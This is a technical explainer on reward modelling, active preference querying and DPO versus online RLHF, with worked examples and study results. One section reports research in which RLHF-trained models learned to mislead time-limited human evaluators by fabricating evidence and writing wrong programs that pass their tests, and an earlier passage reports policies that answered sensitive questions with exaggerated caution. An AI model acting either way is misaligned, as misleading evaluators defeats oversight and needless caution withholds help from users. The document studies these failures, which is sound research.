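A person who doesn't understand a response can ask what it means or decline to judge it, but an ordinary reward model scores any text, including text that no person could evaluate.

Christiano and colleagues let their raters mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. For equal clips, the reward model learned to predict a 50% chance that a rater would prefer either one. The researchers left incomparable pairs out of the training data, so the model never learned which situations had confused people, and it still scored those situations while the agent trained. This may have mattered in the game Q*bert, where the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that the short clips from this game were hard to judge.

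A comparison also omits the reason for the choice. If the preferred response is both shorter and more accurate, one label can't show which difference mattered. The reward model has to learn that from many other pairs, and if brevity and accuracy usually occur together in those pairs, it may reward the wrong one.

Bai's group ran into a related problem with harmful requests. They had asked crowdworkers to choose the *more* harmful of two responses, so the labels taught the reward model what to avoid but little about what makes a good reply. Some early policies responded to sensitive questions with exaggerated caution, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers would have preferred a model that explained why a request was harmful and tried to talk the user out of it. Crowdworkers could have described that kind of reply, but the interface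 only recorded which response they chose.

Some newer reward models learn from written reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model that writes a critique before giving its verdict. A second model learns from human critiques to score the first model's reasoning, which extends the human feedback to examples that people have not critiqued. This recovers some of what people meant, although a written critique can be as wrong as a score.

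A live rater's reasons would also go unused in the simplest setup, since REINFORCE uses only a number. Abstention is easier to use with a live rater, because the algorithm can skip any rollout the rater declines to score. But if people skip all the difficult questions, the policy gets no training on them. Reward models can also approximate abstention. Christiano's group fitted several at once, and disagreement among them is a sign that a person should look at the output.

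### When people are misled too

The case for having people judge outputs during training depends on the assumption that they notice bad ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this assumption by measuring three things separately: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and the automatic reward used in training.

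The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks: answering questions about long stories and writing programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each story answer and ten for each program.

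| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. On the stories, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

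A later replication casts serious doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories at all. Because the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward models had no way to check its answers, persuasiveness was about the only thing left to reward.

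Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that the missing text explains most of the difference. The original researchers told them that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. But the original paper doesn't mention the shortened stories, and it presents the setup as standard RLHF.

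The replication covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The programming result has fewer known problems, although the code also cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts and limited answer length.

The programming result is also more informative about live judging. Wen's group chose the two-test reward because their evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. The reward's scores correlated with the evaluators' judgments at 0.59, almost as closely as the evaluators' judgments correlated with each other (0.63). If the evaluators had scored every program live, they would probably have rewarded many of the same wrong programs.

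A reward model's total error can be split into two parts:

$$R_{\text{model}} - R_{\text{true}} = (R_{\text{model}} - R_{\text{person}}) + (R_{\text{person}} - R_{\text{true}})$$

The first bracket is the error the reward model adds, including the confident tone in the three-response example and the half-learned reward in Pong. Live judging removes this error, and retraining on fresh labels reduces it. Neither method removes the error in the second bracket, which is already in the human judgments, and retraining copies it into the next reward model.

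Studies that use a gold model treat the labeler as always right, so they measure only the gap between the reward model and the labeler's judgments, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They omit the gap between people's judgments and what those people would want if they had time to check, and so understate how far a policy trained on real people's judgments can drift. To measure this second gap, developers can have careful experts recheck a sample of outputs that ordinary raters have approved. The sample should come from the trained policy, since Wen's evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs than on the original model's.

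Reducing human error usually takes more time per judgment, and a reward model makes that time available because it needs far fewer human judgments than live scoring. Live scoring in the earlier example needs 4.1 million judgments of one minute each. The same labor spread over 50,000 comparisons would allow 82 minutes for each one, enough to read a whole story or test a program thoroughly.

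## Choosing which judgments to ask people for

When people keep labeling during training, as in Ziegler's summarization experiment, the reward model still scores every rollout. Developers must then decide how often to update it and which outputs to ask people about. *Active querying* means choosing the outputs whose labels should improve the reward model most.

### Four schedules for collecting comparisons

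In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared four schedules on a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a Google language model. They had 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt.

| Schedule | Responses that raters compare | Updates to the reward model and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Random pairs from the starting model | One round of training, after all the comparisons are in |
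| Periodic | Random pairs from the most recently retrained policy | Both retrained from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons |
| Online | Random pairs from the current policy | Both adjusted slightly after every 64 comparisons |
| Online with active querying | Pairs from the current policy, chosen for how informative the answer should be | Both adjusted slightly after every 64 comparisons |

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on a roughly offline schedule, and Bai's group used a periodic one with a weekly cycle. Christiano and colleagues had already combined online collection with active querying in 2017.

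On the periodic schedule, collecting 200,000 comparisons takes about eight rounds, and both models are retrained in each round. Shorter rounds produce better policies because a reward model goes out of date as the policy changes, but they require more computing. The online schedule avoids this repeated retraining by making small adjustments to the existing models.

### Asking where an ensemble disagrees

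To choose which judgments to ask people for, a system needs an estimate of where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. Systems usually get this from an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons but from different random starting parameters. Their predictions tend to agree on responses like those people have already compared, but each model extrapolates differently to unfamiliar ones.

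For each prompt, the system samples several responses. Every ensemble member then predicts, for every pair, the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. The system asks about the pair whose predictions vary most:

$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\ \operatorname{Var}_z\big[p_z(y \succ y')\big], \qquad p_z(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r_z(y) - r_z(y')\big)$$

Here $r_z$ is the score from ensemble member $z$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry model. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and a person judges only one of them.

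Suppose an ensemble has four members, and the system can ask about one of three pairs.

| Pair | Predicted chance that a person prefers the first response | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of the same answer | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A correct answer and gibberish | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| A short answer and a detailed one | 0.90, 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

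The system asks the person to compare the short and detailed answers. If the person prefers the short one, the loss is 0.11 and 0.22 for the two members that predicted this, and 1.61 and 2.30 for the other two, so fitting changes those two most. The person's judgment of the gibberish would almost certainly match what all four members already predict.

In a real example from Asghari and colleagues, a prompt asked whether a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral".

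### Disagreement that more labels cannot remove

The ensemble's average prediction is 0.5 both for the two wordings and for the short and detailed answers, but for different reasons. People choose between the wordings more or less at random, and more labels won't change that. With the short and detailed answers, the ensemble hasn't yet learned which one people prefer. Researchers call uncertainty that more data can remove *epistemic* and uncertainty that comes from variation in people's choices *aleatoric*.

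If $\bar p$ is the average prediction, the variance of a single yes-or-no answer splits into these two parts:

$$\bar p\,(1 - \bar p) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_z[p_z]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[p_z(1 - p_z)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The total uncertainty is 0.25 for both pairs, but it is all aleatoric for the two wordings and half epistemic for the short and detailed answers. A rule based only on the average prediction would rate the pairs as equally useful and could keep selecting the two wordings indefinitely.

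Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, made the same separation using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Their method, called BALD, selects the question $x$ that maximizes

$$H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big]$$

where $y$ is the answer, $D$ is the data so far and $\theta$ is one plausible setting of the model's parameters. The difference is large when the settings make confident but conflicting predictions. In the example, it is 0.40 bits for the short and detailed answers, 0.01 for the gibberish and 0 for the two wordings.

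Selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement can miss errors that all the members share. If every member has learned to favor a confident tone, their predictions have almost no variance, and the system doesn't ask people for the judgment that would expose the mistake. People therefore still need to check random samples. These samples are also needed to measure the reward model's accuracy, because the pairs selected for disagreement are unusually hard.

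The method can also fail on subjective tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) estimated aleatoric uncertainty for labels of 23 emotions. The estimates correlated reasonably well with how often annotators disagreed, at about 0.5 on validation data. But when the same model was used to select examples for labeling, performance collapsed under BALD and stayed stable under random selection.

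When different groups of people prefer different answers, the choice of rater matters as well as the choice of answers to compare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that choose both together.

### Informative answers that don't improve the policy

Christiano's group used an ensemble of three reward models. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they planned to show, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. To test this rule, they repeated their experiments with randomly chosen pairs, using simulated answers in both cases. On some tasks, the rule gave worse results than random choice.

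The group called its rule a "crude approximation". Three predictions give only a rough estimate of variance, and the rule measures how uncertain a prediction is without measuring whether a better prediction would help the policy. The group suggested choosing questions by their expected value of information, meaning the improvement expected from the answer, but left this to future work.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, sampled 100 responses to each prompt from Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and tested several rules for choosing which two to compare. The highest-variance rule did very well early on but later fell far behind a rule called *double Thompson sampling*. Double Thompson sampling picks a random ensemble member and takes the response it scores highest, then repeats this with other members until it has a different response. Both responses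 therefore have some chance of being the best, whereas the highest-variance rule can use questions to learn how bad a poor response is.

Double Thompson sampling performed as well with about 3,000 comparisons as random pairs did with 30,000. The study used the reward model to choose the best of 100 responses, not to train the language model, and another reward model stood in for the human raters.

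### Efficient Exploration at Scale

In their 2026 study, Asghari and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, trained the policy as well. Their reward model is a copy of the Gemma network with a small added network, or *head*, that outputs the score. Another 100 heads form the ensemble. Each combines a fixed random network with a trainable one, so the heads give different predictions until training on comparisons makes their predictions converge. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

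Each round of training works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the system finds the pair with the highest variance across the 100 heads and asks the rater which response is better.
3. The 64 answers update the main reward model and each of the ensemble heads.
4. The policy trains on two pairs per prompt: the one that the rater judged, and the responses with the highest and lowest scores.
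5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts, and the system pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest. The policy trains on these pairs too, without any rater having judged them.

The policy thus trains on four pairs for every answer from the rater, and three of them are usually unjudged. Even for the judged pair, the training signal is the reward model's prediction, so the rater's choice affects the policy only through the reward model.

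The policy update is a variant of REINFORCE. In place of a score, it multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ by

$$p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that the rater prefers $y$ to the other response. The system applies the update to both responses in a pair. If $p$ is 0.7, then without $\epsilon$ the better response gets +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. The small positive constant $\epsilon$ is what the researchers call an "affirmative nudge". With an illustrative value of 0.05, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15.

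Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoided the worst of the deterioration, but neither worked as well as the nudge. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge works. It adds a constant to every score, which, like subtracting a baseline, doesn't change the expected gradient when the responses are ordinary samples from the policy. But this system samples only from the five most likely tokens at each step, so the nudge makes those tokens slightly more likely and all others less likely. This may keep the text coherent.

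The KL penalty ties the policy to a moving average of its own recent parameters instead of the usual frozen starting model, so the policy can move further from where it began.

With active querying, online RLHF needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the policy that offline RLHF produced with 200,000. At a minute per comparison, that is 333 hours of human labor instead of 3,333. Active querying accounts for only part of this reduction, because the offline setup also trained its policy without the nudge and its reward model only on the starting model's responses. Online RLHF with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF, though not as well as with active querying.

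The paper also projects that a million comparisons with active querying would match a billion with offline RLHF, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the starting model after $n$ comparisons:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The projection assumes that the offline curve holds up to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as the study used. The projection is also sensitive to the fitted exponents. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for active querying as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million comparisons would be about 230.

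### Removing the reward model

To see what the reward model contributes, Asghari and colleagues also tried removing it and updating the policy online from the rater's choices alone. Their best version without a reward model did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with online RLHF that used one.

Fresh comparisons without a reward model therefore beat a reward model trained on old ones, and using fresh comparisons with a reward model beat both. The reward model helped even though the rater answered immediately, which suggests that reward models are useful for more than making up for how slowly people answer during training. It probably helped because it let the policy learn from many more pairs than the rater had judged, including pairs made of the best and worst of 16 responses. It also replaced each yes-or-no answer with a probability that drew on all the earlier answers.

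The evidence has two weaknesses. The paper doesn't identify the methods without a reward model or say how much effort went into tuning them, so a better method of that kind may exist. The test also favored reward models because the simulated rater followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which real people don't do.

### What a simulated rater leaves out

These experiments replaced human raters with a reward model trained on real human feedback and built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than Gemma. It chose at random according to its predicted probabilities, so its answers were noisy. In the 2024 study, a similar simulator gave the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time, slightly less consistent than the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The experiments therefore included this kind of noise, but not tiredness, changing standards or delay.

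The delay would probably be manageable for short responses. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds. If 64 people worked in parallel and took two minutes per comparison, the waiting would total about ten hours. The raters would also have to wait between questions while the system wrote 2,048 responses and updated both models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this waiting among the drawbacks of querying people live.

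The survey adds that the most informative questions can be hard for people to answer. A simulator answers a confusing question as quickly as a simple one, whereas a person may guess. BALD maximizes information gain, which favors questions that people can answer confidently, because a random answer carries no information.

The simulator also scored the final policies, so the experiment could not show whether a policy had learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

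### Results from other active methods

Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier work achieved savings of a factor of two to five, but some recent studies find no savings. The best question to ask seems to depend on what the answer will be used to train.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) collected responses from 30 language models and used several rules to select one pair per prompt. An AI judge labeled the pairs. The study then used each dataset to train a reward model and, separately, to train a policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

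| Rule for choosing the pair | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Highest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The highest-uncertainty rule produced a worse policy than random choice did. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the improvement was less than the 0.02 that the researchers count as significant. Double Thompson sampling, the best rule in the 2024 study, produced a worse policy and a worse reward model than random choice. It found good responses, but a pair of good responses offers little contrast to learn from.

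Picking the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality worked best among these rules. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way gave a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to perform as well as those trained on the full dataset.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends the opposite, arguing that near-ties are the most informative pairs for fitting a reward model. This is partly because the sigmoid is steepest at zero, so a small change in the score gap moves the predicted preference most when the two scores are nearly equal. With equal uncertainty about the gap, the variance of the prediction is nearly eight times as large for a tied pair as for one where a response is predicted to win 90% of the time. The highest-variance rule therefore tends to pick near-ties.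 Answers to them can make a reward model's scores more precise, but they do little to teach a policy trained directly on the pairs which response to favor.

*ActiveDPO* (2025) raises a related objection, that questions chosen for a separate reward model may improve that model without improving the policy, because the policy is trained in a later stage. The paper's method instead measures uncertainty with the language model being trained.

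Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, mixed the highest-variance rule with one that favors comparisons between strong responses. With 1,400 comparisons, the best mixture raised the reward model's accuracy from 56.1% to 59.7%. With 3,500, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 63.5%, and the best setting ignored variance. This fits the 2024 study, where the highest-variance rule helped most at the start. But the model had only 70 million parameters, the larger experiment was run only once, and another model supplied the answers.

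Estimating uncertainty also takes compute. Cercola and colleagues avoid an ensemble by estimating uncertainty only for the reward model's final layer. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) track uncertainty in a small subspace of the parameters and update it as each answer arrives. Another option is to change what the policy writes. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) add a bonus during policy training for kinds of responses that earlier comparisons cover poorly.

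Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the strongest evidence against active querying in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used DPO to train models with up to 7 billion parameters on fresh responses labeled by AI judges. Their active rule chose the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest gap in estimated reward. It gave little or no improvement over random pairs, and each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was stability. In one setting, some runs with random pairs collapsed, and a 2-billion-parameter model lost an average of 9.6 points on standard benchmarks as a result, compared with almost none with active querying.

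A large-gap rule worked well for Melikidze's group but not for Oh's, possibly because 30 different models produce a much wider range of quality than one policy does. Oh's results also conflict less with Asghari's tenfold saving than they seem to, because the two studies used different baselines. Oh and colleagues compared active and random choice using fresh responses for both, whereas the tenfold figure compares active querying with labels collected entirely before training. A developer who moves from offline to online collection could therefore save many labels even with randomly chosen questions.

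## What direct preference methods remove and what they keep

Active querying makes each comparison more useful to the reward model. Direct preference methods such as DPO do not train a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives DPO by rearranging the RLHF objective.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For a prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty:

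$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right]$$

As before, $\rho$ is the frozen starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The best policy has the form already used in the overoptimization example, here with its normalizer $Z(x)$ written out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

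The normalizer makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that no policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

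RLHF can't use the solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. It approaches $\pi^*$ by sampling responses and scoring them. DPO instead uses the formula for the reward. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\rho(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\rho(B \mid x)}\right)$$

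Everything on the right-hand side is a probability that a language model can compute. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts it until it predicts the recorded choices well:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the loss used to fit a reward model, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\rho)$ in place of the score. A response gets a high implied reward if training has made it more likely than it was at the start.

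### One comparison in numbers

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and a labeler has compared two responses to one prompt. Partway through training, their log-probabilities are as follows.

| Response | Starting model | Current policy | Change | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −60 | −58 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −50 | −53 | −3 | −0.3 |

The gap in implied reward is 0.5, so the policy assigns probability 0.62 to the labeler's choice, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both changes were zero, so the predicted probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

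The next step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta$ times the probability the policy gives to the wrong choice. Here the weight is 0.038. For a pair the policy ranked wrongly by a gap of 2, it would be 0.088. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

The example also shows two weaknesses. First, although the implied rewards rank the responses correctly, the policy still produces the rejected response about 150 times as often as the preferred one, because the rejected response started out much more likely. Second, the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so changes of −1 and −6 would give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though both responses would become less likely. The probability they lose has to go to other responses, which people may never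 have judged.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an extreme case with three responses. If the data contain only a comparison between the first two, a policy can minimize the loss by giving the preferred response 1% probability, the rejected one 0%, and the third 99%. In RLHF, such a policy would keep sampling the third response, so the reward model would score it, and the KL penalty would lower its reward if the starting model rarely produced it.

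### Fitted once, with nobody watching

DPO removes the separate reward model and the need to sample and score responses during training. It uses less memory than RLHF and avoids generation, the slowest part of RLHF training. But it uses human judgment in the same way as RLHF. People compare stored responses, developers fit a model to their answers, and nobody judges the responses the policy generates afterward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reward modeling doesn't disappear either, because the log-ratio between the policy and the starting model acts as an implicit reward.

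DPO therefore still amortizes human judgment. In the earlier example, it would need the same 833 hours of comparisons as a reward model, and nobody would have to score the 4.1 million rollouts. Its success is not evidence that people should judge outputs during training.

DPO can't correct the policy on its current outputs. It also can't learn from prompts that have no comparisons, whereas InstructGPT's policy trained on 31,000 such prompts. The first results suggested that these limitations didn't matter.

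Rafailov and colleagues trained one model to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At every KL distance from the starting model, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared the two methods chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%, although PPO had also used unlabeled Reddit posts.

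PPO is difficult to tune, so some of DPO's advantage over it may reflect weak baselines. In the dialogue experiment, the DPO researchers tested a publicly available PPO model and found no setting in which it beat the base model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites later work in which carefully tuned PPO matched or beat DPO on difficult tasks. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports a comparison in which PPO won 42 times, DPO won 30 times, and they tied 28 times.

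DPO remains attractive when reinforcement learning is expensive or unstable. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses it for agents that search for information over many steps. For each task, the system samples several attempts and pairs the two best with the two worst. This yields about 21,000 pairs in total, and the agent doesn't have to run again during training. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a model specialized in statistics, reports switching to DPO after several disappointing runs with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response's score with the average for its prompt.

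### Testing why fresh responses help

A comparison of DPO and PPO changes the loss, the optimizer and the data at once. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed only the source of the responses. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO that pulls the log-ratio gap toward a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely.

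A large "golden" model labeled four public datasets in place of people. In the offline runs, the researchers trained the policy directly on those labels. In the online runs, they first fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels. This model reads two responses and predicts the winner, and they used it to label pairs that the current policy had just written.

Online training reached higher peak performance on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL distance. The offline runs benefited from a search over training settings, while the online runs used one fixed configuration. Both eventually overoptimized. The researchers then tested five explanations for the gap.

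| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data are more varied | Train offline on everything an online run produced, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots |
| Offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Preference models classify better than policies | Compare classification accuracy with the quality of outputs | Preference models were more accurate, but a policy's accuracy didn't predict its quality |
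| The loss is at fault because it pushes responses apart | Imitate the preferred response instead | The gap remained, except on the Chatbot Arena data |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The second result is the most surprising, because training on the finished online policy's responses barely helped even though they were much better than the starting model's. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. A policy apparently learns little from a preference between two responses it would almost never write.

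The offline policies classified the stored pairs correctly 60% to 70% of the time. The online policies did no better than chance on those pairs but wrote better responses. Offline training also lowered the probability of the preferred responses, which the loss allows.

Training still works when the responses are slightly out of date. Tang's group could shuffle the online data slightly without reducing quality, though heavier shuffling did reduce it. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested this directly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by varying how often they updated the copy of the policy that writes responses to the newest version.

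For mathematics, an automatic checker marked which responses were correct. The starting model solved 47.4% of one set of test problems, and offline DPO raised this to 53.7%. Online DPO, GRPO and DPO with a new copy every 100 updates all reached about 58% or 59%. For ordinary chatbot requests, each pair consisted of the responses that a public reward model scored highest and lowest. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, offline DPO won 53.2% of comparisons, GRPO 75.2%, DPO with a new copy every 10 updates 81.6%, and online DPO 83.1%.

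The offline and online runs in this study used the same checker and reward model, so the gap comes from the age of the responses, not the quality of the labels. DPO was competitive when the responses were recent.

If responses can be 100 updates old, people could also label them in large batches and wouldn't need to answer within minutes. *BPO* (2024) suggests that even one extra round of collection helps. Splitting the same total number of comparisons into two phases raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 72.0% to 80.2%. The paper's method also changes the penalty that limits how far the policy can move, so the extra round may not account for the whole gain.

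### Is judging easier to learn than producing?

New responses need labels, and in these studies a model usually supplied them. This is puzzling because a reward model fitted to a set of comparisons can't contain information about people that the comparisons lack, and sampling new responses adds none, since no person judges them. Training the policy directly on the comparisons should therefore work at least as well.

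Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a version of this. If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of scores, and both are fitted perfectly, RLHF and direct training give the same policy. They then show that the results differ in practice, by comparing offline and online training on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using the DPO loss with the same settings for both. In online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the same human comparisons selected the best and worst as a new pair. The online policies did better than the offline ones when GPT-4o was the judge. Adding one online round to a finished offline policy improved it further without new human labels.

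Their explanation is that judging an output is often simpler to learn than producing one. In their maze example, a model can recognize a good route by learning only that it should reach the exit without passing through walls. To produce a route, it has to know which way to turn in every cell. A reward model can learn the simple rule from a few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds the turns. DPO has to infer the turns from the comparisons.

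DPO's implied reward has this difficulty because it is a sum over tokens. Each token's probability has to reflect how good the rest of the response is likely to be, whereas an ordinary reward model gives the finished response a single score.

Several results fit this account:

- Reward models built as a sum of token log-probabilities were less accurate on held-out comparisons than ordinary ones, and DPO's version was less accurate still. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that a separately trained preference model classifies new responses more accurately than DPO's implied one.
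- A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at selecting summaries as one of the same size.
- When the task was to write a two-word summary, where production is nearly as simple as judgment, online training improved the win rate by only about one percentage point.
- Online training gave no improvement when the measure of quality was overlap with a human-written reference summary. A judge has to know the reference to measure overlap, and a model that knows the reference can simply write it.

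The last two tests are not decisive. Two-word summaries leave few possible responses, so the comparisons may have covered most of them. In the overlap test, a reward model that hasn't memorized the references is a poor guide, so no training method could get much from it. Swamy's group claims only that this explanation held up better in their tests than the alternatives did. For instance, if online training simply needed more data, more prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling the training set barely changed the win rate.

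In a theoretical analysis, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for some problems but not others. They construct a case with a sparse true reward, in which RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to recover a useful reward model. But when neither the policy nor the reward model can represent the truth, RLHF, DPO or online DPO may perform best, depending on what each model can represent.

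If Swamy's group is right, a reward model not only saves labor but also lets a policy learn more from the same human comparisons than it could by training on them directly. The advantage should be largest when labels are scarce and tasks are long, and it should disappear with unlimited labels, which would specify the right output everywhere. In the group's experiments, the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as they reduced the data. Asghari and colleagues' results without a reward model are consistent with this.

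Swamy and colleagues compared a model's labels on new responses with human labels on old ones. They didn't test human labels on new responses, so none of this shows that a reward model judges new responses better than people would.

### Online DPO needs a judge

Online DPO brings back the choice that offline DPO avoided, because a person, a reward model or an AI judge must compare each new pair of responses. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, each round samples one response to a prompt from the current policy and another from a recent copy, then updates the policy based on which response is judged better.

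In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an AI judge to compare pairs of the policy's responses, a method they call online AI feedback. The policy was the smallest version of PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, and the judge was the largest. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

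By one estimate, the policy's behavior visibly changed after about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 samples. If people spent a minute on each comparison, that would take about 4,300 hours, about five times as long as collecting 50,000 comparisons for a reward model. Removing the reward model from online training therefore adds to people's work if they judge the samples, but an AI judge can do that work instead.

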